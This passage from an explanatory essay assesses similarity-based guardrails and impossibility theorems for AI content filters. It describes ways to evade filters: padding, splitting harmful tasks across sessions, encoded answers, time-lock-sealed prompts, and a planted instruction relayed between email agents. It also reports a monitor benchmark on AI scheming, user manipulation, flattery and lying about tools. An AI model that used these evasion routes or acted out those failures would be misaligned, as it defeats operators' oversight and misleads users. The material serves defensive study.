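| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0–2.5% | 95–100% | 90% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5–3.7% | 90–100% | 94% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17–21% | 93–100% | 88% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 16–17% | 98–100% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 45–54% | 93–100% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 59–67% | 92–100% | 96% |
| BeaverTails | 78–88% | 88–100% | 100% |
| XSTest | 81–88% | 78–100% | 100% |

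The last column matters most for similarity thresholds, because an allow-list guardrail essentially scores a text by its distance to the nearest safe examples. This distance ranked hateful texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 on six collections of toxic text. But a threshold that accepted 95% of safe prompts missed at least 80% of the harmful texts in every collection, and all of those in AdvBench and XSTest.

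Some of the older methods did worse than guessing. One had an AUROC of 0.11 on the Davidson collection, so it usually scored hate speech as more normal than safe prompts. The way the researchers adapted these methods may partly explain the poor results. Several need a classifier, so the researchers trained one to distinguish safe texts from synthetic background data, and the choice of that data could have affected the scores.

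T3 did much better on hate speech, though the paper overstates its lead. It compares T3's miss rate of 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model, but Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, missed 51.7% in the same test. On the Davidson collection, Perspective missed 10.7% and the better version of T3 missed 3.5%. On Civil Comments, Perspective had a lower miss rate than T3.

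On direct harmful requests, the advantage shrinks and sometimes reverses. DuoGuard, which was trained on harmful examples, had an AUROC of 0.85 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on XSTest, while T3 reached at most 0.73 and 0.68. One of the older methods also beat T3 on XSTest. These prompts are mostly short, plainly worded questions, so they are the near-OOD case.

### Is T3 detecting harm or a different dataset?

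The safe prompts in these tests are mostly instructions and questions to an assistant, while the OffensEval texts are tweets. A filter that only recognised tweets would do very well on this comparison without detecting anything offensive. Testing on harmless tweets would show whether T3 does this, but the tests on toxic text took their safe examples only from the general collections. AdvBench's uniform punctuation probably misled an earlier detector and may have helped T3 too.

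The same problem affects a test on WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts to language models. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from it and the safe ones from their usual sources, although WildGuardMix has harmless prompts of its own. They also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if it was labelled harmless. T3 missed 37% to 38% of the texts in the human-labelled part.

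The researchers did make one comparison within a single source, HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. When they treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. They attribute this to profanity in many of the preferred responses and to the similarity within pairs, which is above 0.95. Their explanation is reasonable, because a rejected response isn't always harmful, but the result is also what one would expect if T3 depends on differences between datasets. An appendix also lists HH-RLHF as one of the four sources of T3's safe training data.

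Two other tests are more encouraging. On OR-Bench, where the safe prompts sound harmful, T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 and missed 22% to 25% of toxic prompts, but for this test the researchers trained it on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. This result shows that an allow-list can handle difficult permitted requests if the operator already has thousands of similar ones.

The other test used HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful demands as a student's questions. T3 missed 2 of 46 prompts, so its true miss rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. This is evidence that sounding educational is not enough to get harmful text past T3. But all 46 prompts came from one rewriting method and the safe prompts came from elsewhere, so T3 may have detected the method's style rather than the harmful content.

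### Other languages and subjects

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works in more than 14 languages without retraining. On one collection of toxic prompts, the support vector version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language tested. But according to the appendix, all the test texts in the various languages were harmful, and the safe prompts came from a single general collection used for every language. A filter that flagged every text in Polish or Korean would get similar results. The consistent scores are therefore as compatible with T3 detecting the language as with the researchers' explanation, that harmful text has the same geometric pattern in every language.

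The claim about specialist subjects has the same gap. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that break rules about computer code or human resources, but the researchers did not test it on harmless prompts about those subjects. T3 might also flag a personnel manager's question about how to word a dismissal letter.

### Verdicts that depend on other texts

T3's low error rates also depend on the two statistics that use the other texts under test. In a separate comparison on four sets of harmful text, the full method missed 0.1% to 1.6% of the texts. It missed 21% to 35% when it used only the statistics based on balls around stored prompts.

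This matters because the verdict on a text can depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose k is 1 and an insult is at a distance of 0.8 from the nearest stored prompt. If the nearest other text in the batch is another insult at a distance of 0.5, the ball around the first insult has a radius of 0.5 and contains no stored prompt, which is a sign that the text is unfamiliar. If the nearest other text is instead an ordinary request at a distance of 0.9, the ball contains a stored prompt and that sign disappears.

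The paper's theory assumes that all the texts being tested come from one source. In a working chatbot, a rare harmful request would usually arrive among ordinary ones. If the experiments scored each harmful collection as a group, T3 had information it would not have in deployment.

T3's results also depend on the encoder. When the researchers switched to larger encoders, T3's miss rate on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. They emphasise that T3 still beat the older methods, but an operator could not assume that a better general encoder would make a better allow-list.

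### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

Testing a filter on unforeseen harms is difficult because most guard models have already trained on huge safety datasets. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then measured how many conversations of each kind the guards caught with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

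They also combined the guard with two OOD detectors. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average safe conversation after adjusting for how much safe conversations vary in each direction. They added a weighted OOD score to the guard's score, using the largest weight that did not reduce the number of familiar failures caught.

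| Type of failure | Guard alone | Guard with both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The paper's averages of 38.8% and 45.7% include a set of familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar types alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. OOD detection therefore helps modestly. It helped about as much as a large increase in model size, since a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors slightly outperformed one with 32 billion and no detector.

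The near-zero results show how a failure can be new to a monitor without looking unusual. When the assistant lies about a tool, only a few words are out of place, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation dilutes them, much as padding dilutes a forbidden sentence. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's internal activations, which may not preserve distinctions that didn't matter in training. Li and colleagues found the same problem with cats and dogs.

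Adding more kinds of harm to the training data was an unreliable alternative. The researchers compared one guard trained on six of the seven types with the combined catches of six guards trained on one type each. With their smallest Gemma model, the single guard caught 70% of the scheming conversations, while the six guards together caught 36%. The single guard did no better on jailbreaks (44% against 46%) and worse on flattery (43% against 50%).

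Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili and measured how many the monitors flagged, a test missing from the work on T3. The guard alone flagged none, but the guard and the Mahalanobis detector together flagged 98.4%. This shows that a filter can flag safe conversations because their language has changed. It doesn't prove that T3 would fail in the same way, since the detector differs from T3.

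Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's safe examples cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of misbehaviour caught. However, the benchmark has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so it cannot show whether the new examples would make the detector miss them.

### What an allow-list costs

An allow-list wrongly blocks permitted requests that are too unlike the operator's examples. If the threshold accepts 95% of permitted requests, someone who sends 20 independent permitted requests has a 64% chance of having at least one blocked. The errors are also unevenly distributed, and the filter may block nearly everything from people who write in a less common language or ask about a rare subject.

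At the same threshold, the better version of T3 missed 59% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With that miss rate, if one request in a hundred were harmful, the filter would raise about twelve false alarms for every harmful request it caught.

The operator can add the wrongly blocked requests to the list, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili. But each addition also admits requests similar to it. A general chatbot has to accept requests on almost any subject, including medicine, chemistry and crime fiction, so its permitted region also includes many requests it should refuse.

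An allow-list works better when a service has a narrow purpose. When Ganguly and colleagues treated mathematics problems as permitted and subjects such as philosophy and cooking as off-topic, nearly every method they tried, including the older ones, separated the two almost perfectly. An allow-list could therefore keep a mathematics tutor on its subject, but it could not stop a student from using the tutor to cheat in an exam, because an exam question looks like any other mathematics problem.

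Adding a list of forbidden examples helps mainly against texts that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but it failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to keyboards and porcupines.

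## Is there a proof that no filter can catch everything?

Tests can show that a particular filter makes mistakes, but not that a better one is impossible. Several papers try to prove the stronger claim. Each proof depends on an assumption, for example that the text is a program, that the filter is much faster than the model it protects, or that the filter has no information about who is asking. How much a proof matters for a guardrail depends on whether the proof's assumption holds there.

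### Judging a program by what it does

Suppose an operator wants a filter that blocks every program that deletes the user's files. Many programs are easy to judge, but the filter has to be right about all of them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that this is impossible, because of a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs behave in a given way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

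The proof shows that a perfect filter would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this for every program. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program P and ask whether it stops.
2. Write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can't touch any files, and deletes the user's files if P stops.
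3. The new program deletes the files exactly when P stops.
4. A filter that judged every program correctly would therefore reveal whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every P, so no such filter exists.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They show that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. When no such algorithm exists, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts, because a programmer could list and correct a finite number of errors to make the filter exact.

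A similarity threshold is an algorithm, so this theorem covers it. It also covers a language model that acts as the filter.

### How much does this matter for ordinary text?

Undecidability matters very little for short messages, because the proof depends on texts of unlimited length and programs that can run forever. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose inputs and memory are limited.

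If messages have at most 200 characters, chosen from 95 printable ones, there are about 10³⁹⁵ possible messages. A table with the right verdict for each would be an exact filter. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact filter always exists when output length is limited. For an undecidable policy, though, no single procedure can build the right table for every length limit. A table of 10³⁹⁵ verdicts would also be too large to write down, but that limit comes from time and storage rather than undecidability.

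Most messages also aren't programs. A reader can tell that "The butler stole the painting" gives away an ending without working out what any program does. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a recipient to cause harm, but their proof requires a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say it is not a theorem about persuasion.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. For any fixed source of texts, some finite collection accounts for more than 99% of what the source produces. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Amer and colleagues prove that this works for every policy and every error tolerance above zero. Undecidability alone therefore does not prevent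 a filter from bounding a source, though the collection may be impractically large and someone has to know which of its texts are permitted.

Rice's theorem is more relevant to assistants that write code and agents that run it. Limits can restore decidability here too. If every program must finish within a set number of steps, a checker can run each one and observe what it does.

The check may still be too expensive. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents whose memory holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B. Suppose that a checker can query such an agent but cannot read its code. To be certain that the agent never requests a dangerous program, the checker may need

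(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

queries. For ten entries with ten possible values each, that is about ten billion. The figure is a worst case, because the agent in the proof goes through every possible state of its memory before it repeats one. Reading the agent's code doesn't solve the problem in general. Franco and Gershenson prove that the task is then PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which most computer scientists expect no efficient method.

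### The same meaning in a different form

Glukhov and colleagues give a separate argument that holds for texts of limited length. It applies to a filter that reads only the model's output, and it makes three assumptions:

- The model can follow an instruction to rewrite its answer by a reversible rule.
- The recipient may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't know which rules the recipient can reverse.
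- If a text is forbidden, a rewritten version is also forbidden for anyone who can recover the original.

Suppose two members of the book club agree that "Soup will be served on Thursday" means "The butler stole the painting". By the third assumption, the sentence about soup is now forbidden between them. They could have chosen any other permitted sentence, so a filter that doesn't know about the agreement can't rule out that a given sentence has a forbidden meaning for its reader. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

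The formal proof pairs equal numbers of permitted and forbidden texts. Some reversible rule turns each forbidden text into its permitted partner, so any permitted output could be an encoded forbidden text.

This kind of pairing is limited as a threat because whoever made the agreement about soup already knew the ending and learns little from the chatbot's reply. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would normally need a rule, such as encryption, that works without knowing the forbidden text in advance. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, and a filter could block anything that isn't readable language. A filter that also reads the user's request might detect the instruction to rewrite the answer, and the strict impossibility result does not apply to such a filter.

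The argument is compatible with the existence of exact filters for short texts because the two results define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, while Glukhov and colleagues define whether a text is forbidden by what its reader can decode.

### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

A filter that judges each answer separately can also let a forbidden answer through in pieces. Suppose the mystery novel has 16 characters. A club member can identify the thief in four questions by asking whether the thief is among the first eight in the cast list, then halving the remaining group each time. Each answer is just "yes" or "no", which the filter can hardly forbid.

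Glukhov and colleagues show that a user can get a forbidden text past any output filter that lets through at least two different answers, provided the model will answer any question about the text. The user recovers the text one bit at a time, so a text of 1,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 requests. Users rarely need that many, because many forbidden texts can be split into larger parts that are harmless on their own.

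The argument assumes that the user knows what to ask for and how the parts fit together, which can be demanding. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. The argument also assumes that no filter blocks the questions and that nothing connects one request to another. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

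Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment that suggests the risk is real. Language models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when given each task whole. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and sent each part in a separate session, the models refused only 5.5% to 17%. These were the models' own refusals, so the figures do not measure how often an external filter would fail.

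An operator can avoid this problem by accepting only pre-approved requests and returning only pre-approved answers. The system then works like a lookup table, and the operator can in principle check every sequence of answers. But with 100 possible answers and five requests, there are ten billion sequences. The system would also be much less useful than an ordinary chatbot.

### What is a time-lock puzzle?

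Operators usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. A theorem from cryptography uses this difference and relies on time-lock puzzles.

A time-lock puzzle is a way to seal a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computing time. Using more computers in parallel doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a well-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then picks a number r and seals the message with the key

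r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square the result, and so on, t times in a row. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n is 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16, the same key. The shortcut saves little with such small numbers, but if n has 600 digits and t is a trillion, the solver needs a trillion squarings and the sender only a few thousand steps.

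Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own. Cryptographers assume it because decades of work have not produced one.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) apply these puzzles to guardrails in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They start with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. They then prove that there is a model, and a second source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. In outline:

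1. A varied source makes many random choices as it writes a prompt.
2. An attacker replaces those random choices with a sealed instruction that looks random. The prompt still reads like any other from the source.
3. The model reconstructs the choices from the prompt, opens the seal and follows the instruction.
4. A filter without enough time to open the seal cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

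If such a filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it blocks about 1% of the harmful ones too. Its AUROC is close to 0.5, and changing the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. The filter can catch all harmful prompts only by blocking everything.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) summarise the speed condition as a model running in time t and a filter running in time t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½, the result would cover filters that take up to roughly a million steps when the model takes a trillion. The theorem does not give a value for ε, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular filter is too fast.

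An embedding filter is the kind of filter the theorem is about, because its encoder is usually much smaller than the language model. Ball and colleagues consider the speed gap between filter and model realistic, because an operator with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use that filter instead of the model.

### The theorem builds a special model

The theorem proves that a model with this weakness can exist, but not that any deployed model has it. Ball and colleagues modify an ordinary model so that it checks every prompt for a sealed instruction, then opens and obeys any it finds. Without that modification, the model would normally treat the same prompt as the innocent text it appears to be.

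The result therefore rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, including models the operator cannot inspect. It leaves open whether fast filters can protect the models people use.

Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a reason not to trust a filter blindly with an unknown model, though it is not evidence about any particular model.

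The proof also requires enough variety in the innocent prompts to hide a sealed message. If a service accepts only 16 fixed questions, the choice of question carries at most four bits, far too few to hide such a message. The short statement of the theorem refers to time-lock puzzles in general, but the full proof uses the repeated-squaring version, which a large quantum computer could break. Ball and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to other puzzles.

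They also prove stronger versions, which assume that the model helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker can use. Even filters slower than the model then fail, provided that they cannot break standard cryptography. A further theorem, on filters that check outputs, also holds for filters slower than the model. But its proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model, so it applies only where harm is very hard to recognise from the text.

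### One text, two right answers

No encoder can distinguish a nurse from a poisoner if both ask about a lethal dose in the same words. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) proves a general version of this that doesn't depend on embeddings.

Suppose an assistant drafts the reply "Dana's number is 555 0142". In one office, Dana has agreed to share the number, and the reply is authorised. In another office Dana has not, and the same reply is forbidden. If the filter receives only the text, it receives the same input in both offices. A filter with a fixed rule gives the same verdict twice and is wrong once. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the filter passes the reply with probability p, and the two offices are equally common, the chance of a correct verdict is

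½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

The proof holds for a filter with unlimited computing power, and for a human reader. It assumes only that the text leaves out a fact on which permission depends, and needs no assumption about cryptography or undecidable problems.

The simplest remedy is for the operator to supply the missing fact, as systems that enforce explicit permissions do. Xiao built 64 such pairs from summaries of contact details. A rule that used only the text was right in 64 of 128 cases, and one that checked the permissions was right in all 128. Both results follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they illustrate the proof but aren't separate evidence for it.

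The proposition does not apply if the operator forbids a text in every setting. For example, a book club that bans spoilers for everyone does not need to know who is asking.

### A perfect score on the wrong label

A filter can also look perfect in a test because the test measured the wrong thing. Researchers often use a proxy, a label that is easier to collect than the one they care about. They might record whether a text repeats a known attack phrase when they want to know whether it would cause harm.

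Xiao proves that a perfect AUROC on a proxy guarantees nothing about the AUROC on the real target. Suppose a filter's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is positive for every text that scores above 0.5. The filter's AUROC on the proxy is then 1. Suppose also that the real label agrees with the proxy for a fraction *a* of the texts, chosen without regard to score, and disagrees for the rest.

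If we draw one text that is actually harmful and one that is actually harmless, the harmful text is in the upper half of the scores with probability a, and the harmless one is in the lower half with the same probability.

| Where the two texts fall | Probability | Chance that the harmful text scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in the upper half, harmless in the lower | a² | 1 |
| Both in the same half | 2a(1 − a) | ½ |
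| Harmful in the lower half, harmless in the upper | (1 − a)² | 0 |

The AUROC on the real label is therefore

a² + ½ × 2a(1 − a) = a

The filter and its perfect score on the proxy are the same whatever the value of a. If a is 0.5, the filter is no better than guessing at the real task, and if a is 0, it ranks every harmful text below every harmless one.

This shows that proxy scores come with no guarantee, but it doesn't show that proxies are usually misleading. Xiao also shows that the AUROC on proxy labels must be close to the AUROC on true harm labels if the filter's scores are distributed almost identically for harmful and proxy-positive texts, and likewise for harmless and proxy-negative texts. Checking this condition requires a sample of texts with both labels.

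### A test of a word-overlap guardrail

Xiao also tested a real guardrail, DonkeyRail, which is meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. It uses three measures of word overlap to compare an agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved. High overlap suggests that the agent has copied an instruction into its reply.

In the experiment, three email agents ran in a row, each receiving the previous agent's reply. Xiao planted a harmless instruction in the first agent's records, asking each agent to do a small sum with a ticket number and pass the instruction on. Each agent had a new ticket number, so copying an earlier answer would give the wrong result. A reply counted as a working relay if both later agents did the sum correctly.

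With the model gpt-6-luna, 19 of 72 versions of the instruction produced a working relay. Xiao also collected 192 legitimate replies, half of which answered requests to quote a record or reuse it as a template.

| | Default threshold | Recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Working relays caught | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Legitimate replies flagged | 70 of 192 | 15 of 192 |

At its default threshold, the guardrail missed eight working relays and raised 70 false alarms. Of those false alarms, 68 were on quotation and template tasks, and the guardrail flagged all 30 replies that fully reproduced the requested text. Xiao then chose a stricter threshold that flagged none of a separate set of legitimate replies. On requests and records in new formats, the guardrail still raised 15 false alarms and caught only one relay.

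In earlier testing, the guardrail had an AUROC of 0.998 on data whose labels exactly matched the presence of one fixed phrase. In Xiao's main experiment, its AUROC for separating working relays from legitimate replies was 0.64. The two sets of texts also differ in other ways, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop.

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of relays caught at the default threshold runs from 35% to 77%, and all the relays used the same sum. A second model, gpt-6.1-sol, produced no working relays. The false-alarm rate depends on the large share of copying tasks, and that share might be smaller in ordinary email.

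Xiao did not test embeddings. An embedding filter might catch some of the missed relays, because an encoder can match a paraphrase to the original even when they share few words. It would probably not solve the problem of authorised quotations, because any encoder gives an exact copy a similarity of 1 to the original.

### Which limits are peculiar to similarity thresholds?

A limit is specific to similarity thresholds if a better reader of the same text could overcome it. Some limits come from missing information, so a human reader would face them too. A person who sees only the question about a lethal dose cannot tell whether a nurse or a poisoner asked it. Someone who sees only one message cannot know that two club members have given a sentence about soup a private meaning, or that a "yes" is the last of four answers that identify the thief. The time-lock theorem applies to embedding filters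 because they are fast, and it applies equally to any other filter of the same speed.

Similarity filters struggle to tell "Do share customer addresses" from "Do not share customer addresses", or to find a spoiler in the middle of a long recipe, though a person can do both easily. They struggle because they reduce each text to a single vector and compare vectors only by angle. These failures do not follow from the general theorems, and a different kind of filter could avoid them.

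For a given encoder and list of examples, a permitted text that scores higher than a forbidden one proves that no threshold is perfect. The operator can keep adding the forbidden texts that get through to the list, which in the extreme amounts to the table of verdicts. If texts have a maximum length, the operator could in principle store every forbidden one and set the threshold at 1. The filter would then make mistakes only where a permitted text's embedding points in exactly the same direction as a forbidden one's. Apart from such cases, the obstacle is the size of the list.

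Franco and Gershenson prove that when programs have no maximum length, a finite list of banned programs always misses some program that does the same thing as a banned one, because anyone can add code that never runs. An allow-list of approved tools has a similar weakness if one of the tools is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The dangerous program can then arrive as the interpreter's input while the agent uses only approved tools.

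The result about banned programs applies to lists of exact copies. A cap around a stored example can contain infinitely many texts, so a similarity filter might catch every padded copy of a banned program. But it would also block any harmless program inside the same cap, and by Rice's theorem, no choice of examples and threshold can catch every banned program without blocking some harmless ones.

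## What can a similarity threshold be used for?

A similarity threshold is good at recognising copies of text or images the operator already has. The book club could store every sentence of the novel's last chapter and block any chatbot reply that reproduces one. An exact copy scores 1, and a copy with one word changed usually scores nearly as high, so the operator can set the threshold well above the scores of ordinary text. This bounds a list, the easiest of the three senses to satisfy. The filter can't distinguish a leak from an authorised quotation, but that doesn't matter if the operator bans the passage in every setting.

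Known jailbreak prompts are a similar case, because people share them on forums and reuse them. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) built detectors from about 17,000 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. Their best detector was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) whose only input was a prompt's embedding. It missed 4% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, a set of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. It missed 81% in ToxicChat, a set from a different source, which is consistent with catching 17 of 91.

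JailbreakHub comes from the same research project as the largest part of the training data, which probably explains much of the difference. Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub their most realistic test, but it is better evidence that embeddings help recognise jailbreaks already in circulation than that they help recognise new ones.

### Screening before a stronger check

An operator can also use a similarity filter to decide which requests deserve a more expensive check. Suppose the filter costs 1 unit per request and a guard model costs 100. If the filter sends 5% of requests to the guard model, the average cost is

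1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6

instead of 100. A false alarm at the first stage costs one extra check, not a refusal, so the operator can use a much lower threshold than a filter that blocks by itself could tolerate.

The guard model never receives the requests that the first stage passes. If the first stage catches 95% of forbidden requests and the guard model catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5%. Someone can evade the system by getting past the first stage alone, and rewording or padding a request may be enough to do that. A deny list is therefore a reasonable first stage for a fixed source of requests, but a poor one against people trying to evade it.

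The operator can instead let only near-copies of approved requests skip the guard model. An unfamiliar request then takes more processing but still gets the stronger check. The remaining danger is a small edit to an approved request, such as changing "Who is the butler?" to "Who is the thief?"

### How much does training add?

Galinkin and Sablotny compared trained classifiers with a plain lookup, which stores both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts and gives a new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. A second version combines the ten nearest neighbours. The table shows results on prompts held out from the same collection:

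| Detector | Encoder | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored prompt | NV-Embed | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.79 |
| Ten nearest stored prompts | NV-Embed | 12.6% | 4.1% | 0.75 |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 13.1% | 2.4% | 0.82 |
| Random forest | Snowflake | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.83 |

With the same encoder, the neural network improved F1 by only 0.03 over looking up the nearest stored prompt. The random forest raised far fewer false alarms than either but missed many more jailbreaks. On familiar data, a lookup with a good encoder and a large labelled store can nearly match a trained classifier. The lookup is also stronger than an ordinary deny list because it uses thousands of permitted examples.

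Of their own models, Galinkin and Sablotny ran only the random forests on ToxicChat, so the comparison doesn't show whether training helps with unfamiliar jailbreaks. PromptGuard, a publicly available detector, did best there, missing 19% of jailbreaks with 2% false alarms. A random forest that used a different Nvidia encoder missed 30% with 5% false alarms. GPT-3.5 missed 9% but flagged 34% of the other prompts. On JailbreakHub, however, PromptGuard flagged half of the ordinary prompts.

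Training matters much more when the distance rule has no forbidden examples. In the tests on model activations, Llorente-Saguer found that the angle from the average safe prompt caught less than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. At the same rate, a cap fitted to labelled examples caught 61%, and the trained direction caught 80%.

Small models can also match large guard models, at least on familiar data. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, retrained an encoder with 67 million parameters to separate safe from unsafe prompts, then trained a classifier on its embeddings. It scored an F1 of 0.89 on Nvidia's AEGIS safety dataset, the same as guard models with 7 billion and 43 billion parameters. The training and test texts were different but came from the same dataset. The comparison also favored the small model,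 because Zheng and colleagues removed the ambiguous cases, while the large models' scores came from earlier work that counted those cases as unsafe.

They report about 0.05 seconds per prompt for their system and more than 140 seconds for LlamaGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. The LlamaGuard figure probably reflects their hardware or set-up, since Llorente-Saguer measured guard models of similar size at 50 to 90 milliseconds. Llorente-Saguer also measured a probe at 26 milliseconds, or about 4 if it reuses computation the protected model already does. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports 44.67 milliseconds for a classifier on embeddings that caught 95.9% of harmful prompts. So an embedding filter may be no faster than a guard model on a suitable graphics processor, though it needs much less memory and runs on cheaper machines.

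### Scoring against permitted concepts

One repair compares each input with something permitted as well as something forbidden. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, applied this to pictures from Stable Diffusion. Their filter compares the CLIP embedding x of a picture with the embeddings of two phrases, an unacceptable one u and an acceptable one a, such as "violence" and "peaceful". It combines the two similarities in the same way as Qiu and Li's detector, which here simplifies to

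p = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 (cos(x, u) − cos(x, a))))

A picture with a similarity of 0.22 to "violence" and 0.20 to "peaceful" gets p = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. At a cut-off of 0.5, the filter blocks the half of the sphere closer to the unacceptable phrase, so changing the acceptable phrase moves the boundary.

Comparing a message with both forbidden and permitted examples makes unrelated padding less effective. Suppose the book club stores "The butler stole the painting" as forbidden and "The butler served the soup" as permitted, and a reworded spoiler has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second. If half of the message is unrelated text whose embedding is at a right angle to all three, both similarities shrink by the same factor, to 0.64 and 0.42. A one-sided threshold of 0.8 now passes the message, but the two-sided rule still blocks it because it is still closer to the forbidden sentence.

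Padding that resembles the permitted example works better for the evader. If the added text has a similarity of 0.7 to the permitted example and 0 to both the forbidden example and the spoiler, the message's similarity becomes 0.64 to the forbidden example and 0.92 to the permitted one, so it passes.

Das and colleagues compared Espresso with Unsafe Diffusion, a neural network that earlier researchers trained on CLIP embeddings of 776 pictures:

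| Concept | Missed by Espresso | Missed by Unsafe Diffusion | False alarms, Espresso | False alarms, Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14% | 39% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 20% | 90% | 8% | 1% |
| Disturbing | 53% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful | 42% | 100% | 6% | 1% |

Training on embeddings doesn't guarantee a better filter. Espresso still missed about half of the "disturbing" and "hateful" pictures, which Das and colleagues attribute to how subjective and varied those concepts are. Some of the missed pictures may be mild, because the test set consists of whatever Stable Diffusion generated from prompts likely to give unsafe results.

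The wording of the phrases has a large effect. On a measure of how well acceptable pictures survived the filter, where 1 is best, the forbidden phrase "Nemo", meaning the cartoon fish, scored 0.37. The phrase "Nemo fish" scored 0.97 on a different set of pictures. Das and colleagues suspect that "Nemo" also matched Captain Nemo. They also tried "clothed" as the opposite of nudity but rejected it because the filter then blocked acceptable pictures with a little bare skin.

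They prove a guarantee for the two-sided rule as well. If a picture scores p and the cut-off is Γ, then changing its embedding cannot reverse the verdict as long as the change is shorter than the fraction

1 − 100/(100 + 2(p − Γ))

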